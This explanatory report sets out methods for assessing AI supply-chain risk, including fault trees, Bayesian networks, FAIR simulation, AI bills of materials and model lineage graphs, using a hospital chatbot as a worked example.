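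At the hospital, the unwanted event is that a patient receives a wrong dose because of the chatbot. For this to happen, the chatbot must suggest a wrong dose AND the pharmacist must miss it. The chatbot suggests a wrong dose if the fine-tune is corrupted (1% of months) OR a guideline is out of date (2%) OR the admissions link returns the wrong patient's record (0.5%). At least one of these happens in about 3.5% of months. If the pharmacist misses 5% of the errors, a patient receives a wrong dose in about 0.17% of months, or about once every 48 years.

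The tree shows that every route to harm passes through the pharmacist. It also depends on the easily overlooked assumption that the pharmacist's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's. If the pharmacist checks doses against the same outdated guideline as the chatbot, the AND gate offers little protection.

Suppose the integrator offers a standby model, and each of the two models fails in 2% of months. If the failures are independent, both models fail in 2% × 2% = 0.04% of months, or about once in 208 years. Now suppose both run on the same cloud, which fails in 0.5% of months and takes both models down. In the other 99.5% of months, they fail together only by coincidence. Both models then fail in 0.5% + 99.5% × 0.04%, or about 0.54%, of months. That is about once in 15 years, some 13 times as often as the hospital expected. If the 2% already includes the cloud's failures, the total is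 0.52%, which hardly changes the conclusion. The true difference is probably larger, because two coincidental failures in the same month may fall on different days, while a cloud failure stops both models at once.

The shared cloud is a common cause of failure, so moving the standby to a separate cloud would reduce the risk of losing both models more than improving the models would. If the hospital found models that failed half as often, both would still fail in 0.51% of months. Keeping the current models but moving the standby to a cloud that was just as reliable and failed independently would lower the figure to about 0.06%.

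The computer maker in NIST's example made the same mistake with circuit boards. It had signed up five suppliers to avoid depending on one, but all five were in the same country, and a new export tax on electronic parts affected them all. Having five suppliers gave the company no protection against this threat, so a count of suppliers would have overstated its safety.

A fault in a widely used model can also affect every firm that relies on it at once, as *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out in its discussion of British financial regulation. This is a problem for insurers, who normally count on their customers having accidents at different times. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but can't easily price linked losses from the failure of an AI provider.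 A hospital that plans to transfer this risk to an insurer should therefore check that the policy covers it.

### Bayesian networks

A fault tree can include a common cause of several failures if someone thinks to draw it, but Bayesian networks are built around such links. *A Bayesian Network Approach for Enhancing Security-Focused Decision Support Systems* (2026) describes a network as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops, together with the probability of each event given its direct causes. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance of any combination of events.

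Arrows run from the cloud to both the main model and the standby. The main model is down in 2.49% of months, counting its own failures and the cloud's. If the staff find it down, they can use Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely it is that the cloud has failed. They divide the chance of a cloud failure (0.5%) by the chance that the main model is down (2.49%), which gives about 20%. The chance that the standby is down too rises from 2.5% before the outage to about 22%, so the standby is least dependable when the hospital needs it. If the provider then confirms that the cloud is working, the chance that the standby is down drops to 2%.

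The ability to update estimates like this is one of the method's main advantages. Its main drawback is the number of probabilities that someone has to supply, which can reach 1,024 for an event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent. Jackson and colleagues add that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated estimates and that standard networks can't represent feedback, such as doctors relying more on a chatbot because it has been reliable so far. They also report that most current models of AI risk assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be connected.

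### Simulating a year's losses

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) produces a range of possible financial losses. It divides a risk into how often a threat event occurs, how likely it is to get past the defences, and how much it then costs. In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each factor, calculates the loss for one simulated year, and repeats this thousands of times.

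Suppose a harmful update to one of the chatbot's components arrives in 20% of years and gets past the hospital's tests 30% of the time. An update that gets past the tests costs the hospital $100,000 in 80% of cases. In the other 20%, it harms a patient and costs $2 million. In 10,000 simulated years, the hospital would lose nothing in about 9,400, $100,000 in about 480 and $2 million in about 120. The average loss is $28,800 a year, although the hospital never loses that amount in any one year. The 1.2% chance of losing $2 million is more informative, because the board can compare a loss of that size with the hospital's reserves.

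In practice, analysts would enter a range for each factor. If they thought harmful updates could arrive in 5% to 40% of years, the average loss would be between $7,200 and $57,600. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) applies FAIR to AI and separates primary losses, such as lost productivity, from secondary ones, such as fines and court judgments. Most of the hospital's $2 million would probably be secondary losses.

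### Published applications to AI supply chains

Few researchers have applied these methods to AI supply chains. Sheh and Geappen surveyed the field in 2025 and found a gap in the systematic assessment of AI supply chain risks. Their own taxonomy identifies suppliers but does not score them.

The most complete attempt to estimate these risks is *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026), which simulated banks that share AI vendors. The model had 60 vendors and 220 banks, linked by about 2,500 service relationships and 1,400 loans and other exposures between banks. The busiest vendor served 194 banks. In each of 150 runs, an attacker compromised one vendor, and the model tracked the damage from vendors to banks and then from bank to bank. An attack on one of the most critical vendors impaired an average of 128 banks at the peak and caused losses of $1.6 trillion. An attack on a vendor of middling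 criticality impaired 71 banks and caused losses of $194 billion. When ten vendors of low criticality failed together, they impaired about 27 banks and caused almost no loss.

The simulation suggests that supervisors should pay more attention to which vendors fail than to how many. But much of this result follows from how Leytes built the model. More critical vendors tended to serve more banks. The model also lets a compromise spread between vendors merely because they serve the same bank, which happens less easily in reality. With a 10% chance of spreading at each step, an attack on one top vendor typically reached 43 of the 60. Leytes states that the data are synthetic and that nobody should read the numbers as a forecast for a real institution.

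*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) offers a simpler score for AI agents, using fixed rules and six inputs: their autonomy, the riskiest tool they can use, how sensitive their data is, their exposure to the outside world, whether they keep a memory, and how weak the controls on them are. The score is meant for sorting agents and doesn't replace expert review. The hospital could use a similar score to decide which of its agent tools to examine first.

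Supplier scores can also be misleading. *AgOSS* (2026) examined open-source farming software with Scorecard, an automated rating of how well a project's maintainers follow good security practice. A project's rating was a poor indicator of the vulnerabilities it had inherited from its dependencies, since maintainers don't control the code in other people's packages. A carefully run project with many dependencies can therefore be more exposed than a sloppy one with few. The study wasn't about AI, but most AI systems also depend on many open-source packages.

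### Estimating without base rates

Every method that uses likelihood faces the objection that there is no reliable record of how often deliberate attacks occur or new technology fails. Gutfraind and Bier argue that full probabilistic analysis is impractical for systems built on language models because nobody can list all the possible failures, let alone count them. Attackers also adapt, which can make past frequencies misleading. If the hospital guards the fine-tune well, for example, they may alter the retrieval database instead.

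The available data support the objection. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) looked for reported problems and, after checking them, kept 50 for applications, 325 for models and 18 for datasets. It found no public database of risks in models and datasets comparable to the CVE list, the standard catalogue of software flaws. Even a much longer list wouldn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many problems went unreported. The objection is weaker for cloud outages and retired AI models, which are frequent enough for buyers to count.

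One reply is to estimate the frequency as a range. Suppose an extra test costs the hospital $10,000 a year and halves the share of harmful updates that get through. With the losses in the FAIR example, the test pays for itself if harmful updates arrive in more than about 14% of years. The assessors only have to know whether the frequency is above or below 14%. If their range is 20% to 40%, they should buy the test. If it is 5% to 40%, they can't decide from the calculation alone, but they know which number to investigate.

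Experts can also estimate the risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models for a related problem, criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks. For one model, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and see the main benefit in showing where experts disagree. They also used language models to simulate the experts. The models' estimates showed less uncertainty than the humans' and gave a lower total risk, so a hospital that asked a chatbot for its probabilities might underestimate its risk.

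Experts also struggle to give informed estimates without data on past incidents, but participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe warned that incident reports are biased and that sources often disagree about the damage. In one of NIST's examples, a committee puts the chance that a foreign government will secretly sabotage a chip at 30%, a precise-looking number that only summarises what the committee believes.

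Assessors can also work through scenarios without assigning numbers. Gutfraind and Bier recommend this, along with more than 100 strategies from fields such as nuclear engineering and medicine, including layered defences and designs that fail safely. An earlier study tried the list on a project to reduce a chatbot's false statements and judged 15% of the strategies both highly promising and new to the project. That result comes from one project and is a judgment of promise, not a measured improvement. The hospital also can't use scenarios to work out how much to spend, and Gutfraind and Bier expect numerical methods to become more useful as data accumulate.

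The hospital could instead use criticality analysis, which ranks risks by consequence alone and so requires no guesses about attackers. A corrupted fine-tune is dangerous whether a criminal, a careless engineer or a failed disk caused it, and the pharmacist's check helps in all three cases. For deliberate attacks, this is probably the best place to start. But it ranks a remote risk as high as a likely one with the same consequences, and the hospital doesn't have the resources to prepare for everything that could hurt a patient.

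So the hospital may use numbers to assess outages and retired models, but assess sabotage by its consequences. Its staff should write down their estimates and reasons, then compare the estimates with what happens. They may never find out whether their estimate for sabotage was right. But if they give each of thirty more ordinary events a 20% chance of happening within a year, and fifteen do, their other estimates are probably too low as well.

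## Bills of materials: listing what an AI system contains

The hospital can't estimate the risk of a component it doesn't know it has. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. Organisations lacked such a list when the Log4j flaw became public. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM, also called an SBOM for AI) adds models and datasets to the list.

### What an SBOM records

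According to *TAIBOM* (2025), manufacturers had long kept bills of materials when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration formalised the idea for software in 2018. The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July with 17 partner agencies from 14 countries. Nine of its 17 data fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author, its date and the tool that produced it. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, hash, hash algorithm and relationships to other components.

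Identifiers are necessary because two producers may give different packages the same name, and one package may have several names. A program can use a standard identifier to look up the right package in a database of known flaws.

CISA's most demanding change from the 2021 version is to call for every component, including transitive dependencies, instead of only top-level dependencies. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't on the list. A single omission could therefore lead the hospital to think it is safe when it isn't. Where information is missing, whoever writes the SBOM should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it.

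### Before, during and after the build

A build turns source code into a program that can run. Before the build, a tool can produce an SBOM by reading the source code and the files that declare its dependencies. This is quick, but some declared packages may not end up in the product. During the build, a tool can record the packages that the build actually fetches. After the build, it can only examine the finished program for traces of its components, such as embedded metadata and characteristic strings of text. A buyer who receives only the finished program has to use this last method. CISA wants every SBOM to name the stage at which it was generated, so that readers know what kind of evidence it contains.

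CISA also writes that tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), from the same month, is less encouraging. It compared the output of four SBOM tools with lists that researchers had compiled by hand for Python, Java and JavaScript projects. In Python and Java, GitHub's tool reported more components than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's found a larger share of the actual components, and a larger share of its entries were correct. For licences, a different tool was the most accurate in each language.

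A longer list isn't necessarily better. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) found that most studies of this kind report accuracy problems. According to *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026), a missing component can hide a real flaw, and a misidentified one can cause a false alarm. Automatic checks that only confirm the required fields are filled in won't catch either error.

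Despite these errors, nobody could do the job by hand for a large AI system. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 transitive packages behind the 48 open-source projects they studied. Spending one minute on each would take one person almost five 40-hour weeks, and many of the packages would have changed by then.

To choose the projects, Cesarano and Monperrus listed the jobs software does in an AI system, such as managing training runs or storing data for searches. They asked a language model to suggest open-source projects for each job. They kept only projects whose use in production was documented by a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, and ensured that every job had at least one project. This method favours well-known projects, and the hospital's chatbot may need only some of those selected.

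Infrastructure that every stage shares, such as container and monitoring software, accounts for just over 60% of the code in the projects themselves, so most entries in an AI system's bill of materials may be for ordinary software. The count also omits anything that package managers can't detect, such as graphics drivers that load when the system starts, and an SBOM that relies on package managers would omit the same components.

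### What the G7 list adds for AI

For a model, training takes the place of the build. A tool that runs during training can record each dataset as the program loads it. After training, the weights contain no package names or version strings, so the model's entry depends on what its maker wrote down. Many makers publish a model card, which describes the model's purpose, training data, test results and limitations. Model cards are written mainly for people, while an AIBOM puts the supply chain information into fields that a program can search.

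In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries worked on it with the European Commission, building on the outline in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Example from the hospital |
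|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself: author, date, tool, signature, stage of production | The integrator wrote the record after installing the chatbot |
| System properties | 9 | The system as a whole: components, producer, version, data flows, intended field | Questions go from the chat window to the model, which can query the admissions system |
| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, version, producer, hash, architecture, training methods, limitations, licence | The general model, the medical fine-tune and the embedding model |
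| Datasets | 10 | Name, content, origin, hash, sensitivity, statistics, licence | The medical texts behind the fine-tune |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software that the system needs to run, and a link to a list of hardware | The hosting provider's drivers and chips |
| Security properties | 4 | Safeguards, certificates, the producer's security policy, where to find known vulnerabilities | Filters on what goes into and comes out of the chatbot |
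| Performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime | Hours of downtime per month |

The working group states that the elements "are not mandatory" and do not create requirements, standards or legislation. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the French agency ANSSI, presents them as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from such a record, and says they are expected to change as AI develops.

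AI systems are software, so the G7 elements supplement the general ones. CISA's July document also applies to AI software, but it adds no fields for models or datasets and refers readers to the G7 list for those. Nine of the G7's ten metadata elements are the same as CISA's.

The two lists differ in places where models differ from code. CISA wants one producer for each component, while the G7 list allows several for a model, since one company may train it and another fine-tune it. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another needs to operate. The G7 definition also includes a component largely derived from another. If the medical software firm had changed all the base model's weights and delivered a complete new model, that model would run without the original file, so only the G7 definition would clearly cover its link to the base model.

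*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the G7 list can't serve as a minimum because it isn't mandatory and because some elements, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in quite differently. The second objection is stronger. CISA's general list doesn't create new requirements either, but a buyer can still write it into a contract. If a contract calls for a description of security controls, though, the hospital could get anything from one sentence to a hundred pages.

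Friedman and Leiserson propose a shorter starting list. For a model, it covers the name, version, identifiers, hash or equivalent, licence, supplier, original maker, the models it derives from, and links to further documents. The list for datasets is similar. They would leave some items for later, such as the data's country of origin and how people cleaned it, because these are hard to define consistently. Their list is probably a better first request for the hospital, whose integrator could fill in much of it within days.

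The G7 group also considered adding a system's level of autonomy, which would help readers judge how much damage a compromised system could do. It decided against a separate element, partly because jurisdictions may treat autonomy differently. A bill of materials could therefore contain every G7 element without making clear whether the chatbot is allowed to change an admissions record or only read it, so the hospital should ask about that separately.

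### SPDX and CycloneDX

A data format determines how to write down the information on the agencies' lists. CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX is a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX comes from the non-profit security organisation OWASP Foundation and the standards body Ecma International.

| | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| How it covers AI | An AI profile and a Dataset profile, which are sets of extra fields | Models and datasets are types of component, and a model's entry can contain a model card. People call such a file an ML-BOM |
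| Typical AI fields | Field of use, type of model, compliance with standards, energy use, limitations | Task, architecture, datasets, test results, limitations, fairness |
| How it shows what a model derives from | Relationships between entries | A "pedigree" section that lists the model's ancestors |
| Latest step | Release candidate of version 3.1, January 2026 | Ecma standard, second edition, December 2025 |

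Both formats leave most of the AI information optional, so a valid file can contain almost nothing about the model. To conform to SPDX's *AI* profile, a record must give two licences for each model, the one its supplier declares and the one the record's author concludes is correct. But the field list in ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* shows that the model's type and limitations are optional. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires a file to give the format's name and version, but makes even the file's serial number optional.

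SPDX 3.1 extends the format beyond software with profiles for services, hardware and supply chains, and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 (Bennet, 2026, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*). These additions could help the hospital describe a chatbot that runs on other companies' machines. For most buyers, though, the choice of format isn't very important. CISA advises them to accept any widely used format that works with other tools.

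*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a four-month test of the SPDX approach at a large multinational software company. The AIBOM fields covered everything on the checklist that the company's developers had to complete, but only 60% of the fields in its model cards. Although this result comes from one company, it suggests that an AIBOM won't replace the model card.

### A sample record for the chatbot

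The hospital could write its own record from what it knows. This shortened version uses invented names and follows the pattern of CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "authors": [{ "name": "Example Hospital" }]
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "medical-fine-tune",
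      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "publisher": "Example Medical Software",
      "name": "clinical-advice-model",
      "version": "2.1",
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "name": "Proprietary" } }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "publisher": "Example AI Company",
            "name": "general-model",
            "version": "unknown"
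          }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "clinical question answering",
          "datasets": [{ "type": "dataset", "name": "unknown" }]
        },
        "considerations": {
          "technicalLimitations": ["unknown"]
        }
      },
      "properties": [
        { "name": "hospital:weights-hash", "value": "unknown" }
      ]
    },
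    {
      "bom-ref": "retrieval-database",
      "type": "data",
      "publisher": "Example Hospital",
      "name": "guidelines-and-patient-records",
      "version": "2026-12-01",
      "data": [{ "type": "dataset", "classification": "confidential" }]
    }
  ]
}
```

The hospital can describe its own database, and it knows the name and version of the product it is buying. It can't fill in four fields: the version of the base model, the training data, the fine-tune's limitations and the hash of the weights. The hash is unknown because the model runs on the hosting provider's computers and the hospital never receives the file. CycloneDX's hash field accepts only a real hash, so the hospital has noted the gap under "properties".

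The integrator can probably supply the version. The medical software firm should know its model's limitations and what it used for the fine-tuning, though perhaps not what the AI company used for the base model. The hosting provider could calculate the hash in minutes, but the hospital would have to trust that the provider had used the right file.

The hospital has to write "unknown" in all these fields even if its suppliers know the answers. Only a supplier that writes the record itself can mark a field as withheld. This is a good reason for the hospital to ask each supplier for a record, since it would learn what the supplier doesn't know and what it is withholding.

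### How complete the documentation is

If anyone can download the base model, the hospital could try to fill the gaps from the model's public page. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much such pages contain. They started with 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran a free OWASP tool on each, which collects the published information into a CycloneDX file and scores the file's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

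| Information | Share of files that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a code repository | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a research paper | 14% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The average score overstates the quality of the documentation. Before any penalties, a file gets 20 points for basic fields that the tool fills in automatically, such as the format's name. Nearly every file gets another 8 for naming a supplier and a purpose. Almost every file has a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contain more than placeholder text.

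Other results may understate how much the models' makers documented. Seven fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, are empty in every file. Model cards often describe intended use, so the tool probably missed the information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may affect which fields appear. The figures for licences and datasets are probably more reliable, because Hugging Face has separate metadata entries for both.

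Models with one kind of documentation tend to have others. Where a model's page named its datasets and linked to a paper, 49% of the files also listed limitations, compared with 7% where it did neither. A buyer could use these details to sort candidates quickly, although a paper doesn't make a model safe. The study covers only public models on one website, so it doesn't show how well companies document the models they sell as a service.

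Tools with access to the training process can do better. *AIGen* (2026) describes one that logs training runs and uses a small language model to turn the logs into AIBOM entries. In a test on eight open-source projects, its developers judged 59% of the 124 fields it produced to be free of errors and another 32% to have only minor omissions. The remaining 9% lacked important information or contained mistakes. The test was small, and the developers were rating their own tool. The medical software firm could use such a tool, but the hospital couldn't, because it has no access to the training process.

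### Objections and replies

People often complain that bills of materials go out of date. CISA says producers should issue a new one with every release, which is practical for software that changes a few times a year. Cloud services change much more often, and CISA acknowledges that a constant stream of SBOMs could overwhelm suppliers and customers, so it suggests that suppliers let customers' software fetch a snapshot on request. The hospital could take one on the first of each month and whenever the integrator announces a change. It would still miss unannounced changes between snapshots, so it also needs its regular clinical test questions.

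Hosted models are harder because the customer can't check an entry even when the supplier has filled it in. Friedman and Leiserson recommend listing such gaps as "known unknowns". The model remains just as opaque, but the hospital could use the list to choose a vendor with fewer gaps, or to keep a model with many gaps away from questions about doses.

AI agents raise a different problem because they may choose their tools while they are working. An agent may also start another agent that disappears when its task is done. Friedman and Leiserson concede that an AIBOM can't fully capture what such a system is doing at a given moment, and they consider the methods for monitoring it too immature to require of everyone. If the integrator limits the chatbot to five approved tools, the AIBOM can list them all, and a log can record which ones it used. But a list made in advance can't be complete if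 the chatbot may look for new tools online.

Suppliers also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Many of the largest AI companies treat their training data as secret, so buyers know least about the most widely used models. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that companies may also have legal reasons for secrecy, because some data licences forbid disclosure and revealing what data they used may increase their liability.

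Friedman and Leiserson propose a compromise in which suppliers would keep full records internally and answer specific questions from customers. For instance, a European company could ask for a certificate that the training data met data protection rules, without seeing the data. Cesarano and Monperrus similarly propose signed statements that confirm one fact about a model and reveal nothing else. Under either arrangement, the customer has to rely on the supplier or an outside assessor. Friedman and Leiserson argue that contract law and penalties for false claims would discourage lying, but these help only if someone eventually discovers the lie. The compromise is still better than the usual general assurances, because customers can more easily hold a supplier to a specific answer.

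The most practical objection is that few buyers will read the lists. There is little research on how the lists are used. *A Dataset of Software Bill of Materials for Evaluating SBOM Consumption Tools* (2025) found no public collection of SBOMs for testing the tools that read them, and assembled 46 from Java projects to start one. Supporters reply that software can read the lists instead and compare them with databases of known flaws. Producers can also issue security advisories that state whether a flaw affects their product, which saves customers from investigating harmless matches. The G7 group itself warns that an SBOM for AI isn't sufficient without such tools.

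This reply is convincing for software packages, but less so for models and datasets. They have no equivalent of the CVE list, so a scanner has little to check their entries against. For now, those entries are mainly useful for answering specific questions, such as whether the chatbot derives from a base model that has just been in the news. The hospital can test its records before such a question arises by picking a package and a base model, asking the integrator whether the chatbot contains them, and timing the answer.

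## Tracing which models and datasets a model descends from

A chatbot's own bill of materials may not be enough for an integrator to tell whether the chatbot derives from a base model that has just been in the news. The bill may name the parent model, but that model's own parents are usually recorded by another company, if at all. A lineage graph joins these records into something like a family tree of models and datasets.

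### Parents and children

Cesarano and Monperrus define the graph's nodes as artefacts, such as models and datasets, and its edges as the steps that turn some artefacts into others. Each edge runs from a parent to a child, and most steps involve more than one parent.

| Step | What happens | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A program learns a new model's weights from data | One or more datasets |
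| Fine-tuning | Further training adapts an existing model | The existing model and the new data |
| Merging | A program combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them | Every source model |
| Distillation | A small model learns to imitate a larger one's answers | The larger model and the data used for the lessons |
| Compression | A program stores the weights less precisely to save memory | The original model |

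A merged model can inherit a fault from any of its sources, so anyone looking for the fault's origin has to trace all of them. A compressed model has only one parent, but people often call it by the parent's name. It needs its own node in the lineage graph because it can give different answers from the original, especially on tasks that need precise arithmetic, such as calculating a dose.

Cesarano and Monperrus would also put decisions in the graph, such as the test score a model must reach before release. If a company lowers the required score, it may ship a different version of the model even though the data and training haven't changed.

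### Searching backward and forward

Suppose the medical software firm merges its fine-tune with a chat model that writes more clearly, and the hosting provider compresses the result. The graph then has seven nodes. The chat model's maker hasn't said what data it used for fine-tuning, so the graph shows only one of that model's parents.

| Item | Known parents |
|---|---|
| Web text | None |
| Medical texts | None |
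| Base model | Web text |
| Medical fine-tune | Base model, medical texts |
| Chat model | Base model |
| Merged model | Medical fine-tune, chat model |
| Compressed copy, which the chatbot runs | Merged model |

If the chatbot keeps recommending twice the right dose of a drug, the firm can search backward for the source of the error. It starts with the compressed copy, whose parent is the merged model. The merged model's parents are the medical fine-tune and the chat model, and their parents are the base model and the medical texts. The base model comes up twice because it is a parent of both, but the firm only has to follow it once, to the web text.

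The other six items are all ancestors, so the search hasn't ruled anything out, but the firm now knows what to test. If the merged model gives the right dose, compression probably caused the error. If the medical fine-tune gives the wrong dose and the base model doesn't, the firm should check the medical texts and its own fine-tuning.

A forward search identifies which models to recall. If a publisher finds a misprinted table in the medical texts, the firm follows the edges from parent to child and reaches the medical fine-tune, the merged model and the compressed copy. The base model and the chat model can stay in use. For a fault in the web text, the search would reach all five models. A model found this way doesn't necessarily have the fault, because later training may have removed it. If the fault is dangerous, though, it makes sense to withdraw the models before testing them.

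A computer can quickly run either search on millions of nodes, but getting a complete graph is much harder. Four links connect the web text to the compressed copy by way of the medical fine-tune. If companies have an independent 80% chance of recording each link, the chance that all four are on record is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

With a second route through the chat model, a forward search from the web text has a higher chance, about 56%, of reaching the compressed copy. The medical texts have only one route, with three links, so a search from them succeeds 51% of the time. The chance that all seven links in the graph are on record is 21%. Complete chains may be somewhat more common in practice, because a firm that documents one model carefully probably documents its others too. But when a link is missing, the search returns a shorter list with no sign that it is incomplete.

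### The LAION-5B recall

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that researchers had found known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators. The researchers identified more than 3,000 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

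The researchers recommended that developers withdraw models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Doing this thoroughly required tracing the dataset forward to every model derived from it. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, no software connected the dataset to those models, so nobody could list them all.

The dataset was also hard to withdraw. It consisted of links to images on other people's websites, and IT World Canada reported the observatory's view that open datasets are difficult to clean or stop distributing when no central authority hosts the data. David Thiel, who wrote the observatory's report, told Fortune (2023) that nobody should have released a dataset scraped from the entire internet without much more rigorous checks. A cleaned version with thousands of links removed came out in 2024. It helps people who train new models, but it doesn't change models already trained on the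 old version.

A similar search today would still miss most models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% declared any training datasets.

### Maps of the Hugging Face graph

Parents are somewhat better documented than datasets, and several research groups have used Hugging Face's metadata to map how models descend from one another. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models named a parent. They mapped about 63,000 models from the documented part of the site. Language models formed a deep and complex family that included almost a third of the total. Merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models, so a hospital is more likely to have to trace several lines of descent for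 a chatbot than for software that reads scans.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models. One family began with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and grew to 147 models over five generations. The original had 18 children, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest compressed copies. All the later generations came from two of the fine-tunes. If IBM had notified only the makers of those 18 models about a fault, most of the family's developers would not have heard about it directly from IBM.

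Laufer and colleagues also found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms. The licence on the last model in a chain may therefore list rights that the model's maker was not entitled to grant.

The share of models with a declared parent hasn't improved. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* put it at 29.6%. In March 2026, 25.8% of the site's 2,751,212 models had lineage metadata, according to *TensorDex* (2026). Some models without this metadata are base models with no parent to declare, so these percentages aren't the recording rate in the 80% calculation. Even among the most popular fifth of models, 54.3% lacked lineage metadata. Existing entries can also be wrong, because users often copy metadata from other models' pages.

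Researchers can recover some links by combining several metadata fields, as *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) did. But a map that suits statistics could be dangerous to use in a recall. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) assembled 141,669 parent-child pairs and kept only the most downloaded parent of each merged model, which avoids counting the same model several times. If the map kept only the chat model as the merged model's parent, a search from the misprinted medical texts would find the medical fine-tune but miss the chatbot.

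These maps mostly show whose weights a model started from. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) also covers models that wrote, filtered or graded another model's training data. Its system, ModSleuth, uses an AI agent to read papers, model pages and code, then repeats the process for each model or dataset it finds. Starting from four well-documented releases, it produced a graph with 2,526 nodes and 9,112 links, with chains up to eight links long. If each link had an independent 80% chance of being found, an eight-link chain would be found in full only 17% of the time.

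One of the chains leads to SmolLM3, a small open model. Its training data included mathematical web pages chosen by a classifier trained on ratings from Meta's Llama 3. SmolLM3's page doesn't mention Llama. Llama 3's licence forbids using the model's output to improve most other language models, but it's unclear whether that covers such an indirect use. Even the models' developers hadn't known about some of the links ModSleuth found. Adhikesaven and colleagues first tried to draw such graphs by hand, but after many hours on a single model they still didn't have a reasonably complete one.

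### How far flagged models have spread

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced the downstream use of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged by January 2026, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. They searched public GitHub code for the models' names, followed the parent tags on Hugging Face, and looked for applications on Hugging Face Spaces, where people publish working demonstrations.

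| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Public code | 3,757 flagged models (22.1%), with 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages from 111 repositories that refer to flagged models |
| Derived models | 419 children of 136 flagged models, with 22,963 downloads in all |
| Deployed applications | 1,239 applications that refer to 657 flagged models |

One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, appeared in all four places. It had more than 655,000 downloads, 24 children and references in 449 repositories and 82 applications. Only four of the children had moved to a safer file format, and the scanner hadn't examined most of them. Across the whole study, only 43 of the 419 children were themselves flagged. A buyer who checks only the model they plan to use could therefore miss a warning about its parent.

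Nguyen and colleagues then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None included a step that verified the model's origin, compared its hash or removed unsafe content. The method finds common patterns, so it could overlook a check that only a few projects perform, but the result suggests that such checks are at least rare. In 553 places, the code loaded a flagged model in a way that left it open to the weakness the scanner had reported.

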